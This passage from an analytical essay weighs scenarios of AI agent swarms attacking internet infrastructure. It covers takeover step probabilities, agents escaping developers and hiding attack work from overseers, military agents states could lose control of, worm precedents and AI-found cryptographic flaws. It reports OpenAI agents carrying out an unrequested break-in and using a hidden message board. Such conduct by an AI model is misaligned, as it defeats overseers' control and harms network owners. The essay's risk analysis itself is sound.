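None of this came true. A scientist at NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia later described the immediate effects of the 2007 attacks as "minimal" or "nonexistent". LinuxSecurity's *I Was Wrong* mentions another analyst who had predicted an electronic Pearl Harbor by the end of 2003, which did not happen either. As late as 2019, Lawson wrote that no cyberattack had come close to the catastrophic impacts in these scenarios.

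Lawson's 2011 paper also examines whether society would collapse if a cyberattack did cause mass disruption, using evidence from earlier disasters. In the 1920s, military theorists argued that modern countries were so interconnected that bombing would quickly paralyse them. The Second World War destroyed more cities than any other conflict, but Britain, Germany and Italy all increased their electricity generation during it. Even in Hiroshima, survivors restored power to some areas within a day of the atomic bomb.

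The closest case to a cyberattack on the power grid was the accidental blackout of August 2003, which affected 50 million people in the United States and Canada for two days. It cost between four and ten billion dollars, and one report attributed as many as eleven deaths to it. But New Yorkers did not panic, and within minutes ordinary people were directing traffic at most junctions.

If Lawson is right, a swarm that blacked out a large region for two days would do about as much damage as a very expensive accident, and would not end civilisation. When New York's blackouts in the 1930s caused little disorder, bombing theorists replied that a deliberate attack would be worse than an accident, and the war proved them wrong. The same objection could be made to Lawson, but a better one is that most of the disasters Lawson cites left somewhere unharmed that could send help. If a swarm could do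 lasting physical damage, it might attack everywhere at once and keep attacking during the repairs.

Exaggerating the danger also does harm. C4ISRNET (2019) cites experts who thought constant worry about doomsday had distracted the United States from Russia's actual attacks in 2016. James Lewis, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, said the country had concentrated on critical infrastructure and so built a "cyber Maginot Line" that its opponents easily went around.

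Laplace's rule of succession is a crude way to judge how much this record should count against the new warnings. If something has not happened in *n* years, the rule puts the chance that it will happen in the next year at 1/(*n* + 2). There was no electronic Pearl Harbor in the 31 years from 1995 to 2025, so the rule gives 1 in 33, or about 3 per cent a year. This figure deserves little confidence, because the rule assumes no other knowledge of the risk and no change in conditions. But it shows that thirty years of false alarms are compatible with a risk that a government would want to prepare for.

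In 1998 Smith argued that a military team would struggle to build effective viruses because few people understood the target systems well enough, private companies paid those people better for productive work, and no engineering school taught virus writing. The team would also need inside information about the systems it meant to attack. AI agents greatly weaken all of these reasons except the need for inside information. The old record is therefore strong evidence against the claim that a PC and some patience are enough to attack infrastructure, but much weaker evidence against a warning based on a new supply of skilled labour.

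### Ten steps at 80 per cent

Smith also argued that one scenario could have failed for any of several reasons. In one part of Eligible Receiver, an exercise run by the US National Security Agency, the attackers imagined emailing as many people as possible to say that the 911 emergency number had failed. Everyone would then panic and call 911, and the system would crash. Smith replied that people would expect to hear such news on television, that many internet users would recognise a hoax, and that many of the people who relied on 911 had no internet connection.

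The same reasoning applies to swarms. Suppose a takeover needs ten steps, including escaping from the developer's computers, finding new ones, breaking into many kinds of network and avoiding removal. If each step has an 80 per cent chance of success and the steps are independent, the chance that all ten succeed is about 11 per cent (0.8^10). Something similar happened on a small scale in Anthropic's October experiments, where its models could do many of the tasks but could rarely complete the whole sequence reliably.

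The result depends heavily on the figure for each step:

| Chance of each step | Chance that all ten succeed |
|---|---|
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The figure for each step has to be the chance of success *given that all the earlier steps succeeded*, and people can easily set it too low. Agents that have already escaped, found computers and broken into hundreds of networks have shown that they are very capable, so their chance of succeeding at the next step is probably well above 80 per cent.

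Suppose an attack takes ten steps, and next year's agents are equally likely to be excellent hackers, with a 99 per cent chance of success at each step, or mediocre ones, with a 61 per cent chance. The average chance at each step is 80 per cent. If each step had an independent 80 per cent chance, all ten would succeed about 11 per cent of the time. In this example the figure is about 46 per cent, because excellent agents would probably complete the whole sequence.

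An attacker can also try again. With three independent attempts at each step, the chance of getting past one step rises from 80 to 99.2 per cent, and the chance of getting past all ten rises to about 92 per cent. Real attackers do rely on making many attempts. Schneier, in *AI as Cyberattacker*, quotes Anthropic's account of a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude against roughly thirty organisations and got into a small number of them, which can be enough for spying.

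Repeated attempts help most when there are many similar targets and failure has few consequences. A swarm could try thousands of companies and ignore the ones that kept it out. But it might get only one chance to leave its developer's data centre unnoticed, and a failed attempt would warn the people watching. The attempts may also share a weakness, so a thousand of them could fail for the same reason.

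So neither 11 nor 92 per cent is a useful estimate of the danger. The calculation is more useful as a reason to list the steps and ask which ones the agents could attempt only once.

### Who gains from the warning

Some critics think Anthropic issues such warnings because they are good for business. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, describes a loop in which Anthropic releases the most capable model it can, publishes a report about how dangerous capable models are, and then asks for rules that only a few companies can afford to follow. Trent adds that frightening claims about a product's power also attract investors and staff. Martin made a milder charge, detecting "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in Anthropic's October experiments.

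People also pointed to financial interests behind the warnings of the 1990s. Smith noted that a 1997 Pentagon advisory report recommended an immediate $580 million investment in computer security research, and that one of its primary authors was an executive vice president of SAIC, which sold computer security. SAIC also employed Ronald Gove, who had spoken of an electronic Pearl Harbor two years earlier.

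Anthropic clearly has an interest in how governments regulate AI. According to Trent, it spent more on lobbying in the first half of 2026 than in the whole of 2025. It is harder to show that this interest explains the warning. Trent also cites Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, who said that the fear-mongering had finally paid off when the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's models. LeCun meant this as mockery, but the export controls suggest that frightening governments can cost a company money.

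Many people inside the industry also seem to mean what they say. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, O'Callahan (2026) wrote that he signed the July statement because he agreed with it, and that everyone he knew who signed it was sincere. Signatures are weak evidence of sincerity, since the signatories included co-founders of Anthropic (Fortune, 2026), who have plenty to gain. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September over safety concerns is better evidence, because he gave up a job.

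The sceptics have interests as well. Several of them work for companies that sell the established security controls they recommend.

Proof of a commercial motive could weaken the warning as evidence, but it would not show that the warning is false. Suppose a reader already thought there was a 5 per cent chance of a takeover within a year. If Anthropic would issue the warning whether or not the danger was real, the figure should stay at 5 per cent. If Anthropic were twice as likely to issue it when the danger was real, the figure should rise to nearly 10 per cent. The motive gives no reason to go below 5 per cent. Trent seems to accept this, and concedes that swarms able to write attack code, persist and hide are a real security problem.

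Motive therefore matters most for claims that nobody outside the company can check. By contrast, outsiders could check the claim, which newspapers and officials repeated hundreds of times, that hackers had broken into Pentagon computers 250,000 times in 1995. Smith explained that the Pentagon had received about 500 reports, assumed that only 0.2 per cent of intrusions were reported, and multiplied by 500. Once people knew this, they could judge the figure without wondering who stood to gain from it. Readers can't check Amodei's "hundreds of billions of dollars" in this way, so they have to decide how far they trust him.

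Smith proposed an independent group to assess such threats, with well-paid staff who had no financial ties to security companies. Twenty-eight years later, the specialists Johnson interviewed still complained that AI companies faced no truly independent review.

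## The case that the scenarios understate the danger or put it in the wrong place

Some critics of the swarm scenario accept that AI could soon do enormous damage to computer networks, but think this would take much less than a takeover of the internet, or that the damage would come from something other than a rogue swarm.

### A few suppliers would be enough

Many otherwise different networks run the same products, as the faulty update of 2024 showed, which weakens the sceptics' argument that the internet is too varied for anyone to take over. These shared products are why Rahul Madduluri, whom Sabin interviewed, thought a swarm could do global damage through a few software providers.

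As an invented example, suppose a supplier has 20,000 business customers, and breaking into each one takes 20 hours of skilled work. Attacking them separately would take 400,000 hours. Even if breaking into the supplier took 10,000 hours, the fellowship report's minimum for a major state-backed operation, the attacker would do a fortieth of the work.

Kevin Mandia, founder of the security firm Mandiant, also expects attackers to be selective. In Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), he predicted that the first catastrophic AI-enabled attack would hit one industry or a few specific targets, because it makes no sense to use the best weapons on everything. Phil Tonkin of Dragos, a company that protects industrial systems, told The Independent that the "big one" might just be widespread failure after an attack on "the wrong system at the wrong time", rather than anything dramatic.

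Many organisations also depend on the same free software. Wilson (2026) reports in *The AI cyber threat is already here* that the programming language PHP runs about 70 per cent of websites, and that in August 2026 American researchers used AI models to find flaws in it that had gone unnoticed for more than a decade. One of these flaws could let an attacker take control of the computer behind any website that had not installed the fix, according to *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz quotes Dan Lorenc, whose team heard before the announcement that something was coming in PHP and found the flaw that same night. Attackers who heard the same rumour might have found it too.

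Jack Nelson's remark that agents need only be "good enough" fits some of these targets better than others. A large software company would probably notice thousands of clumsy attempts to break in, but a few volunteers maintaining a code library might not, although big companies may rely on their code just as much.

The few-suppliers argument supports a smaller version of the swarm scenario. It makes very large damage more plausible, but not a lasting takeover, since a supplier that discovers the break-in can often send a fix to the same customers. It also makes the swarm less necessary, since the Russian hackers who used SolarWinds to reach the American government were humans and numbered far fewer than a million.

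### Criminals and spies with better tools

Wilson reports that many security professionals think AI leaders' focus on theoretical worst cases distracts people from the existing danger of AI-assisted crime and warfare. One of them is Robert Lee, the chief executive of Dragos (not Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute). Lee thinks the situation is less bad than people want to imagine but "worse than most people realise", and that defenders could win but will not.

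The biggest change so far is in attacks on operational technology (OT), which used to take rare expertise and months of expensive planning. The United States and Israel built a physical replica of Iran's centrifuges to test the Stuxnet malware before using it against Iran's nuclear programme in 2009. Experts quoted in Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (2026) said that AI has cut the time and expertise hackers need to understand specialised equipment, though it has not fundamentally changed how they break into such systems.

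In a break-in at the water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, AI made the attacker more ambitious, but not successful. The attacker was looking for data to steal until learning that the network included a connection to operational technology (OT). Claude identified this connection as a valuable target and, when told to attack it, tried to guess passwords. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) reports that the attempt failed, and that Dragos found no evidence that the attacker saw what lay behind the connection.

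Attackers also have many software flaws to exploit. Programmers have known for decades how to write fairly secure software, but it takes longer, and companies have usually been in a hurry to sell. Cheap AI labour can find these flaws, whoever directs it.

The crime figures are less clear than Lee's warning suggests. Charl van der Walt of the security company Orange Cyberdefense told Wilson that the extortion attacks the company tracks rose from about 1,500 in 2020 to 7,100 in 2025, and reached 7,500 in the first nine months of 2026. They grew by about 36 per cent a year up to 2025, and will grow by about 41 per cent in 2026 if the rest of the year is similar. So extortion was growing almost as fast before AI agents became skilled hackers, which fits van der Walt's view that AI is revealing the security problem and not driving it. Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry worm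 in 2017, said that most criminals use AI for phishing, or tricking people into giving away their passwords. They have little reason to buy zero-days when phishing gets them in for free. Hutchins suspects that the most capable states are different, and are stockpiling advanced attacks that nobody will see until they use them.

Other observers also expect people to direct the attacks. Klippenstein (2026), in *Is the AI Apocalypse for Real?*, writes that American intelligence agencies think AI magnifies existing threats. Even the October newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, an organisation known for its concern about extreme risks, described growing fears of a "hackpocalypse" in which AI-assisted hackers take out large parts of the internet (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #84*).

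Lee locates the danger in human attackers, some of whom may use swarms of their own, rather than in a rogue swarm. This is a good argument about what defenders should do first, because people are already committing these crimes, but it doesn't show that a rogue swarm is unlikely. Defenders don't always have to choose between the two dangers, since fixing an old security flaw keeps out both criminals and runaway agents. The trade-off is greater in policy, since placing outside evaluators at AI companies would do little to stop phishing.

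### Weapons that a state could lose control of

In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) argue that states will develop AI agents that plan and carry out cyberattacks entirely by themselves, and may then lose control of the agents.

They think two groups of researchers have overlooked this danger. AI safety researchers usually imagine losing control of a future superintelligence, and say little about exactly how it would cause damage. Military ethicists mostly study robots that kill, but a robot that nobody controls soon runs out of fuel and ammunition. Software needs neither and can copy itself.

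Dubber and Lazar first argue that such a weapon is feasible. They use a standard model from the defence company Lockheed Martin, which divides a cyberattack into seven stages, from gathering information about the target to achieving the attacker's aim. In mid-2025 they judged that specialised AI tools could complete the first six stages with little or no human help. The last was harder, because an agent inside a messy real network has to decide for itself what to do. Nobody had reliably joined the stages together, and there was no public evidence that any state had used such a weapon. But they considered building one a much smaller problem than building a superintelligence. In the attack on Hugging Face a year later, OpenAI's agents completed a break-in that nobody had asked for, which suggests that Dubber and Lazar were right.

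States have two reasons to want these weapons. Governments already threaten one another's infrastructure, because cutting off electricity, fuel or water puts great pressure on a country. An automated weapon could also serve as a "cyber dead hand", which would retaliate even if an enemy had destroyed the government or cut it off from the internet. This would appeal to smaller countries that cannot afford nuclear weapons. Dubber and Lazar expect an arms race in which states use their agents before testing them properly.

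A state might lose control of an agent during an operation, or an agent might escape during development. It might copy itself because it had discovered that this helps with its task, or because its developers designed it to. It could spread whole copies around the world, or split one model across many machines and keep spares of every part, so that the surviving machines could replace any that defenders found. Defenders could never be sure they had removed all of it, and might have to rebuild large parts of the world's telecommunications. Dubber and Lazar admit that a split model would work badly over slow and unreliable connections, but they expect a well-funded state to solve this within a few years.

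They answer three objections:

- AI agents may be too fragile to work without supervision. Dubber and Lazar reply that computer networks are easier for software to understand than a battlefield, because they follow precise rules. In 2017 the worms WannaCry and NotPetya caused more than $14 billion of damage without being able to adapt at all.
- AI models are so large that defenders might notice them being copied. But thieves have taken hundreds of gigabytes from large organisations without anyone noticing in time, and an agent could install complete copies only on a few powerful, neglected machines.
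- Governments could ban such weapons. Dubber and Lazar think a ban would fail, because cyberweapons are cheap and easy to deny, and a state cannot reveal its methods to inspectors without making them useless. A ban might also make defenders complacent.

Their own remedies also fall into three groups:

- To stop the weapons spreading, governments should avoid operations that could leak them, and should never give them to proxy groups. Researchers should weigh the risks before they publish models that can attack networks by themselves.
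- To fight an escaped agent, defenders need systems that notice unusual behaviour as well as known malware. They also need ways to lure the agent into isolated machines or feed it false information, and tools that help internet and cloud companies spot it copying itself.
- To limit the damage, operators should divide their networks, keep manual controls that work without a computer, and store essential records offline.

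The paper explains why the agents would attack infrastructure at all, which Karnofsky left out. Somebody would have built them to do it. It explains less well why a state would lose control of them, since governments want weapons they can call back, especially when a mistake could start a war. The best precedent is NotPetya, which Russian military intelligence released against Ukraine and which spread to companies around the world. So a state may well release something it cannot contain. But NotPetya could not look for new ways in after people had fixed their machines, so it is weak evidence of how long an adaptable weapon would last.

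The measures against spreading rely on voluntary restraint, which Dubber and Lazar don't expect a ban to produce. Manual controls and divided networks look more promising because a country can adopt them without trusting its rivals, and they help whether the attacker is an army, a gang or an escaped agent.

This argument supports the swarm scenario but changes where the swarm comes from. It also strengthens two of the scenario's weaker premises, because a military designer could build agents to work together and to survive attempts to remove them. Amodei's proposals are poorly suited to this version, since a military laboratory is unlikely to let outside evaluators in.

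### Accidents without an attacker

Paul Nakasone, a former head of both the National Security Agency (NSA) and US Cyber Command, pointed out that states know the risks of attacking the United States, which might not limit its response to cyberspace. This was one reason the experts interviewed for Axios' *The Big One* thought accidental escalation at least as likely as a deliberate attack. In that article, Nakasone worries that a state that has already broken into systems essential to food or water could lose control of an AI agent there and accidentally cause an outage, but his own words, printed in Axios' newsletter, are about a "non-nation-state actor" with a less effective model. The accident would be much the same in either case, but a state is more likely to have the necessary access. Hackers linked to the Chinese government are already known to have broken into American infrastructure.

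An accident of this kind needs few steps, because the intruder already has access and the agent only has to do something clumsy. The accident would probably happen in a poorly protected sector such as water, and it might affect only one region. This is a small version of Dubber and Lazar's scenario, with one escaped agent in place of a self-repairing network.

In *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World* (2026), Bruce Schneier distinguishes people who use AI to hack from AI systems that hack by themselves without malice. He thinks the second could be more destabilising.

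Another scenario involves no hacking at all. *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom*, an essay on Schneier's website, imagines a disaster in July 2028 that begins with a minor bug at a company which manages traffic for many large internet services. The trouble then spreads as follows:

1. AI agents at the affected companies automatically start up servers at other cloud firms.
2. Agents at those firms mistake the sudden demand for a cyberattack, so they refuse new customers and slow down existing ones.
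3. Some companies switch to servers on their own premises, which use more electricity, and the power utilities' agents respond with rolling blackouts.
4. Millions of self-driving cars lose their connection and pull over, which leaves ambulances and fire engines stuck in traffic.
5. Small investors' trading agents try to profit from the confusion and send share prices up and down until governments close the markets.

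Hundreds of people die, although every agent has done what its owner wanted. The essay compares this to a "flash crash", a sudden collapse in prices caused by automated traders reacting to one another, but one that spreads across every kind of network.

The essay presents its story as fiction, with details that experts will probably dispute. The third step is the weakest. Moving work from a cloud firm's servers to a company's own mostly shifts electricity demand to another place, so it would be more likely to overload a few local grids than to cause blackouts everywhere. The first two steps are much more plausible. A defensive agent has to guess whether a flood of requests is an attack, and if thousands of similar agents make the same wrong guess at once, they could do the damage themselves. People can cause something similar, as in November 2026, when American officials blamed a series of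 outages on the rush to install security fixes.

The essay argues that this danger gets little attention because companies will pay for protection from attackers, but nobody sells protection from everyone else's well-behaved agents. It therefore recommends that governments fund research into how such failures could happen, and that AI companies test how their models behave together. It also suggests a universal identity system for agents, similar to the addresses computers use on the internet.

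The cascade is an alternative to the swarm scenario. It also involves a great many fast agents causing serious harm, but the agents don't have to break into anything or share a goal, and their owners willingly pay for the computers they run on. Better defence might make a cascade worse if it relies on more agents that react automatically. But a cascade would probably be easier to stop than an attack, because the agents' owners could switch them off and the agents wouldn't resist.

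### Abilities that no human has

Karnofsky and Steinhardt mostly imagined agents about as capable as skilled people and made them dangerous through numbers and speed. Their scenarios may underestimate what a single agent could do.

Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in a joint statement on 5 December 2026 that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography keeps messages secret and lets a computer check who sent them. It relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. The weaknesses are in this mathematics and have always existed, so human cryptographers had either missed them or kept them secret.

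Equipment from different manufacturers may use the same cryptography, so Numa Dhamani's objection about the internet's variety might not apply to a serious enough cryptographic weakness. Computers also check cryptographic signatures to confirm that a software update comes from its supplier. Anyone who learned to forge these signatures could send out false updates in a supplier's name without breaking into the supplier's systems.

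The announcement does not show that anyone can do this. Anthropic and OpenAI say that the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards, newer methods that use different mathematics and that the American standards agency NIST chose to withstand future quantum computers. The companies did not name the affected methods or explain how they found the weaknesses. Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that nobody has said publicly whether the discoveries break the affected standards or only weaken the assumptions behind them. In separate papers, Anthropic described theoretical weaknesses in two post-quantum methods, but Johnson says these weaknesses are not serious enough for people to stop using the methods.

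On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) called the encryption flaws found by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, while a statement by three federal bodies, including the NSA, found no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) also reports that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two. They could both be true, because a spy who records encrypted messages now may be able to read them in a few years, which matters much more for state secrets than for online shopping.

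The remedy is to adopt the newer standards before anyone can exploit the weaknesses. The NSA urged operators of national security systems to move faster and, as Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, to make their systems able to change methods quickly in future. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their move forward by several years, to the first half of 2027. Keeping the details secret may not gain much time, because two companies made such discoveries separately within months, and they point out that American laboratories are not the only ones. Lorenc's experience with PHP also suggests that knowing there is something to find helps a searcher.

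These discoveries support the premise that AI could break into systems that have so far held out. They also show a gap in how people describe swarms, because a multiple of human speed can't describe work that no human has managed. A single agent able to find such a weakness might be more dangerous than a million agents without that ability.

For the same reason, the discoveries give little support to the rest of the swarm scenario. A spy agency that found a way to read everyone's messages would not need a swarm, and would have good reason to keep the method secret. In this case, the people who found the weaknesses told the government and began to replace the affected methods. Defenders would want this outcome, but it depended on the most capable models belonging to companies that chose to report what they found.

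## What numbers and speed add to an attack

Much of a cyberattack is ordinary work, such as reading code, searching for flaws and testing ways in, and the enormous AI populations estimated by Karnofsky and Steinhardt could do a great deal of it. But some parts of an attack go no faster with more agents, and a thousand copies of one model may have little more knowledge than a single copy.

### The workload model

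The 2023 fellowship report, which appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site, reduces the question to arithmetic. It describes an attack with four quantities:

- *W*, the workload in hours of skilled human labour
- *N*, the number of agents
- *V*, their speed multiplier
- *F*, the fraction of their actions that go to the attack, which is small if they have to hide it from their overseers

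The attack then takes *W* / (*N* × *V* × *F*) hours.

The report's minimum workload of 10,000 hours is based on past operations by states. Technology executives told the US Senate that at least 1,000 engineers had worked on the SolarWinds break-in, but some of these executives had a reason to exaggerate because the intruders had got into their companies. The report therefore assumed 200 people working 40-hour weeks for eight weeks, or 64,000 hours. It also guessed that a group would need at least 10,000 hours just to assemble a thousand servers around the world to hide behind, as one Chinese group had done. By another estimate, ten engineers spent two to three years on the Stuxnet malware, or about 40,000 to 60,000 hours.

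These figures are all estimates, and some are intuition by the report's own account. They also describe how much work such operations took for people using the tools of the time. Still, 10,000 hours is a cautious minimum for an attack of this kind, and readers can easily rerun the formula with a different number.

*F*, the share of the agents' actions that goes to the attack, matters most in the report's examples. Ten agents at five times human speed would need 23 years if one action in a thousand went to the attack. The hundred agents would need twelve weeks while hiding their work, but only 20 hours if they escaped to unsupervised machines, because *F* would rise to 1. The report called an *F* of 0.1 unrealistic for supervised agents, because people would notice a tenth of the work going missing. That may have been too optimistic about supervision, since OpenAI's agents used their message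 board for months before anyone there noticed.

The formula converts a swarm into an equivalent number of human experts but has no term for skill, so it only works if the agents can do every kind of work the attack needs. If there is an essential step that none of them can do, the attack never finishes, however large *N* and *V* are.

### The part that has to wait

Suppose 1,000 agents each work at five times human speed and do nothing but attack. Together they do 5,000 hours of human work every hour, so they would finish a 10,000-hour attack in two hours. This assumes that they can divide and speed up all of the work.

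The computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that extra processors speed up only the part of a job that they can share. The same is true of agents. If 5 per cent of the 10,000 hours is spent waiting for something in the outside world, those 500 hours remain however many agents there are. The agents can share the other 9,500 hours of work and finish it in just under two hours, so the whole attack lasts about 502 hours, or three weeks.

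| Attackers | If all the work can be divided and accelerated | If 5% must wait on the outside world |
|---|---|---|
| 200 human experts | 50 hours | 548 hours |
| 1,000 agents at 5 times human speed | 2 hours | 502 hours |
| 1 million agents at 5 times human speed | 7 seconds | 500 hours |

If none of the work has to wait, the thousand agents finish in one twenty-fifth of the time the 200 people take. If 5 per cent of it has to wait, the agents take only about 8 per cent less time than the people, and adding another 999,000 agents saves two hours.

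Real attacks involve waiting. In October 2019, hackers got into SolarWinds' system for distributing software updates, but customers didn't install the infected update until the following spring. Other attackers have to wait for an employee to open an email or an administrator to log in. Attackers who want to stay hidden may also choose to work slowly, because a thousand agents exploring one company's network at full speed would be easy to notice.

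Nobody has measured how much of a typical attack is spent waiting, and the result is very sensitive to that share. If it were 0.1 per cent instead of 5, the thousand agents would finish in 12 hours. Some other work has to happen in a fixed order even though it doesn't depend on the outside world, such as studying a program and then writing an attack based on what the study found. Faster agents shorten this work, but adding more agents doesn't. If the 5 per cent consisted entirely of such work instead of waiting, agents at five times human speed would need about 102 hours. Speed and numbers are therefore not interchangeable, although the fellowship report's formula multiplies them.

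Waiting limits how quickly a swarm can finish one attack, but has much less effect on how many attacks it can carry out, because an agent waiting for an administrator at one company can work on another. In 500 hours, the thousand agents could do 2.5 million hours of human work, enough for about 260 major attacks if the waits overlapped. Adding agents therefore increases the number of attacks more than the speed of each one. This suits a criminal who wants many victims, or a state that can spend weeks preparing to disrupt many utilities on the same day.

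Three weeks would also give defenders a chance to notice the attack, but only if someone were looking. The SolarWinds hackers went undetected for over a year.

### Copies with the same blind spot

A large number of agents can also make a large number of tries. If each try has a 1 per cent chance of finding a way into a system, and the tries are independent, the probability that at least one of 500 tries succeeds is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99 per cent.

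Attempts by 500 human experts might be close to independent, because the experts trained in different places and learned different techniques. Copies of one model share the same training, so if one copy overlooks a type of flaw, the others are likely to miss it too. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that all the copies share a blind spot that hides every way into the system, and that otherwise each try independently has a 1 per cent chance of success. The chance that at least one of 500 tries succeeds is then only about 40 per cent, and it would still be about 40 per cent with half a million tries.

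Using different models helps much more. If an attacker splits the 500 tries evenly between two models, and each independently has a 60 per cent chance of a blind spot, the chance of success rises to about 60 per cent. With five models it is about 77 per cent. In practice the gain would be smaller, because AI companies train their models on much of the same text. An attacker who rents models from several companies could still get some of this benefit, but a runaway swarm in one developer's data centre probably could not.

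Copies of the same model can behave differently because its output is partly random and they may start from different files or guesses. One copy may therefore find something the others missed, but this variation can't add knowledge that the model lacks. The copies' similarity is an advantage once one of them succeeds, since whatever worked for it will probably work for the rest.

Trying again would clearly help in some tests. UK AISI found in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small company network, in 3 of 10 attempts. If each attempt has a 30 per cent chance of success, at least one of five attempts will succeed about 83 per cent of the time.

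Adding more agents may not help with the hardest problems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports tests in which models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39 per cent of the challenges graded "Hard", up from 17 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any of those graded "Elite". A handful of failures isn't enough to tell whether each attempt has a tiny chance of success, in which case a swarm would succeed by trying often enough, or no chance, in which case a million copies would also fail.

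### What happened with fast worms

Computer worms are the best precedent for an attack that relies on numbers and speed, because each infected machine helps to infect more. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, analysed the worms of 2001 and argued that an attacker could realistically gain control of a million machines, and perhaps ten million.

Their first case, Code Red, attacked Microsoft web servers in July 2001. Each copy chose internet addresses at random and tried to infect the machines there. The first version was an extreme case of copies with a shared blind spot, because a programming mistake made them all generate the same "random" addresses in the same order. New copies mostly retried addresses that earlier ones had already tried, so the worm grew only at a steady rate and never infected many machines. Six days later somebody released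 a version that fixed this mistake and otherwise differed only in what it did to its victims. It infected more than 359,000 machines in a day.

Staniford and colleagues described the growth of the corrected version with an equation that biologists also use for epidemics:

*da/dt* = *K a* (1 − *a*)

Here *a* is the share of vulnerable machines that the worm has infected, and *K* is the number of machines that each infected machine can find and infect per hour at the start. While *a* is small, the worm grows exponentially. As *a* approaches 1, most attempts reach machines that are already infected, so growth slows and then stops.

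For Code Red, *K* was about 1.8 per hour. At that rate, the number of infected machines at first doubles every 23 minutes, and it rises from a tenth of the vulnerable machines to nine tenths in under two and a half hours. When Code Red resumed on 1 August, *K* had fallen to about 0.7, which suggested that people had repaired slightly more than half of the vulnerable machines in eleven days.

In an attack that spreads like this, the starting number of attackers makes little difference. Starting with a thousand infected machines instead of one skips only ten doublings, which is just under four hours for Code Red. A higher *K* makes every doubling shorter. In a simulation with 300,000 vulnerable machines, Staniford and colleagues cut the time to infect nearly all of them to about 15 minutes by making the worm scan faster, giving it a list of likely targets in advance and reducing duplicated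 effort.

A real worm, Slammer (also called Sapphire), spread at this speed on 25 January 2003. It exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software that had had a fix for six months. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) estimated in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute. Within ten minutes the worm had reached more than 90 per cent of the vulnerable machines, at least 75,000 in all. They measured a doubling time of 37 minutes for an earlier worm, Code Red.

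Slammer spread much faster than Code Red mainly because it didn't have to wait for replies. Code Red had to contact a machine and get a reply before it could attack, and many addresses never replied. Slammer fit into a single 404-byte message, so an infected machine could send copies as fast as its connection allowed. It therefore avoided nearly all of the waiting that, under Amdahl's law, comes to dominate the total time as other steps get faster.

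*Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) found that the worm reached its full rate of 55 million attempts per second after about three minutes. Its growth then slowed because the copies were competing for the same bandwidth and some networks had collapsed under the load. Defenders had almost no effect on its growth. Many sites began to block the worm within an hour, which was quick for human administrators, but by then it had infected nearly every machine it could.

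Slammer's random-number generator was faulty too, so each copy could reach only some of the internet's addresses. But the copies started from different values, depending on how long each machine had been running. Unlike copies of the first Code Red, they didn't all miss the same addresses, and together they covered nearly all of the internet.

Slammer contained no instructions to harm anything, and most of the damage came from the congestion it caused. Airlines cancelled flights, cash machines failed, and emergency operators in Bellevue, Washington couldn't use their data-entry terminals. Such congestion would help an attacker who wants disruption, but it would hinder a swarm of agents that needs the internet to control machines or share what it has learned.

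An AI swarm couldn't double every few seconds by copying itself as Slammer did, because Slammer's code was 376 bytes long and a leading AI model is at least a hundred million times larger. But an agent could stay where it is, spend days finding a flaw, and then write a small conventional worm to exploit it, as researchers at Calif did with the help of AI models. The worm would spread much faster than the agent could copy itself.

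Agents could add most to an attack by finding many flaws, including zero-days, because this would increase the number of machines they could infect. In the growth equation, *a* is a share of the *vulnerable* machines, and Slammer stopped at around 75,000 because few others had the flaw it needed. Extra speed would matter less, since Slammer already spread too fast for people to stop.

A slow worm may be more dangerous than the fastest one. Staniford and colleagues also described a worm that would spread only when infected machines contacted others during normal use. It would produce almost no unusual traffic, and they thought it could infect more than ten million machines.

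### A hardened network for $168

Worms relied on flaws that their creators had already found. Judging what a swarm of agents could do against well-protected systems requires knowing whether a single agent can find a way in by itself.

Before December 2026 the evidence mostly came from easier tests. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* explains that AISI measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete, based on how long those tasks take human experts. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length at which models succeed 80 per cent of the time had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, a nearly sixfold increase per year. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months.

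Then AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from its hardest *cyber range*, a simulated network for practising attacks. The network, called Zero Energy, belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no deliberate weak path for models to find.

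The network described in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) has separate sections for ordinary business, administration and research. Each model had to gain administrative control of the research section, starting from a computer that could reach the network but had no account on it. AISI told the models only this goal.

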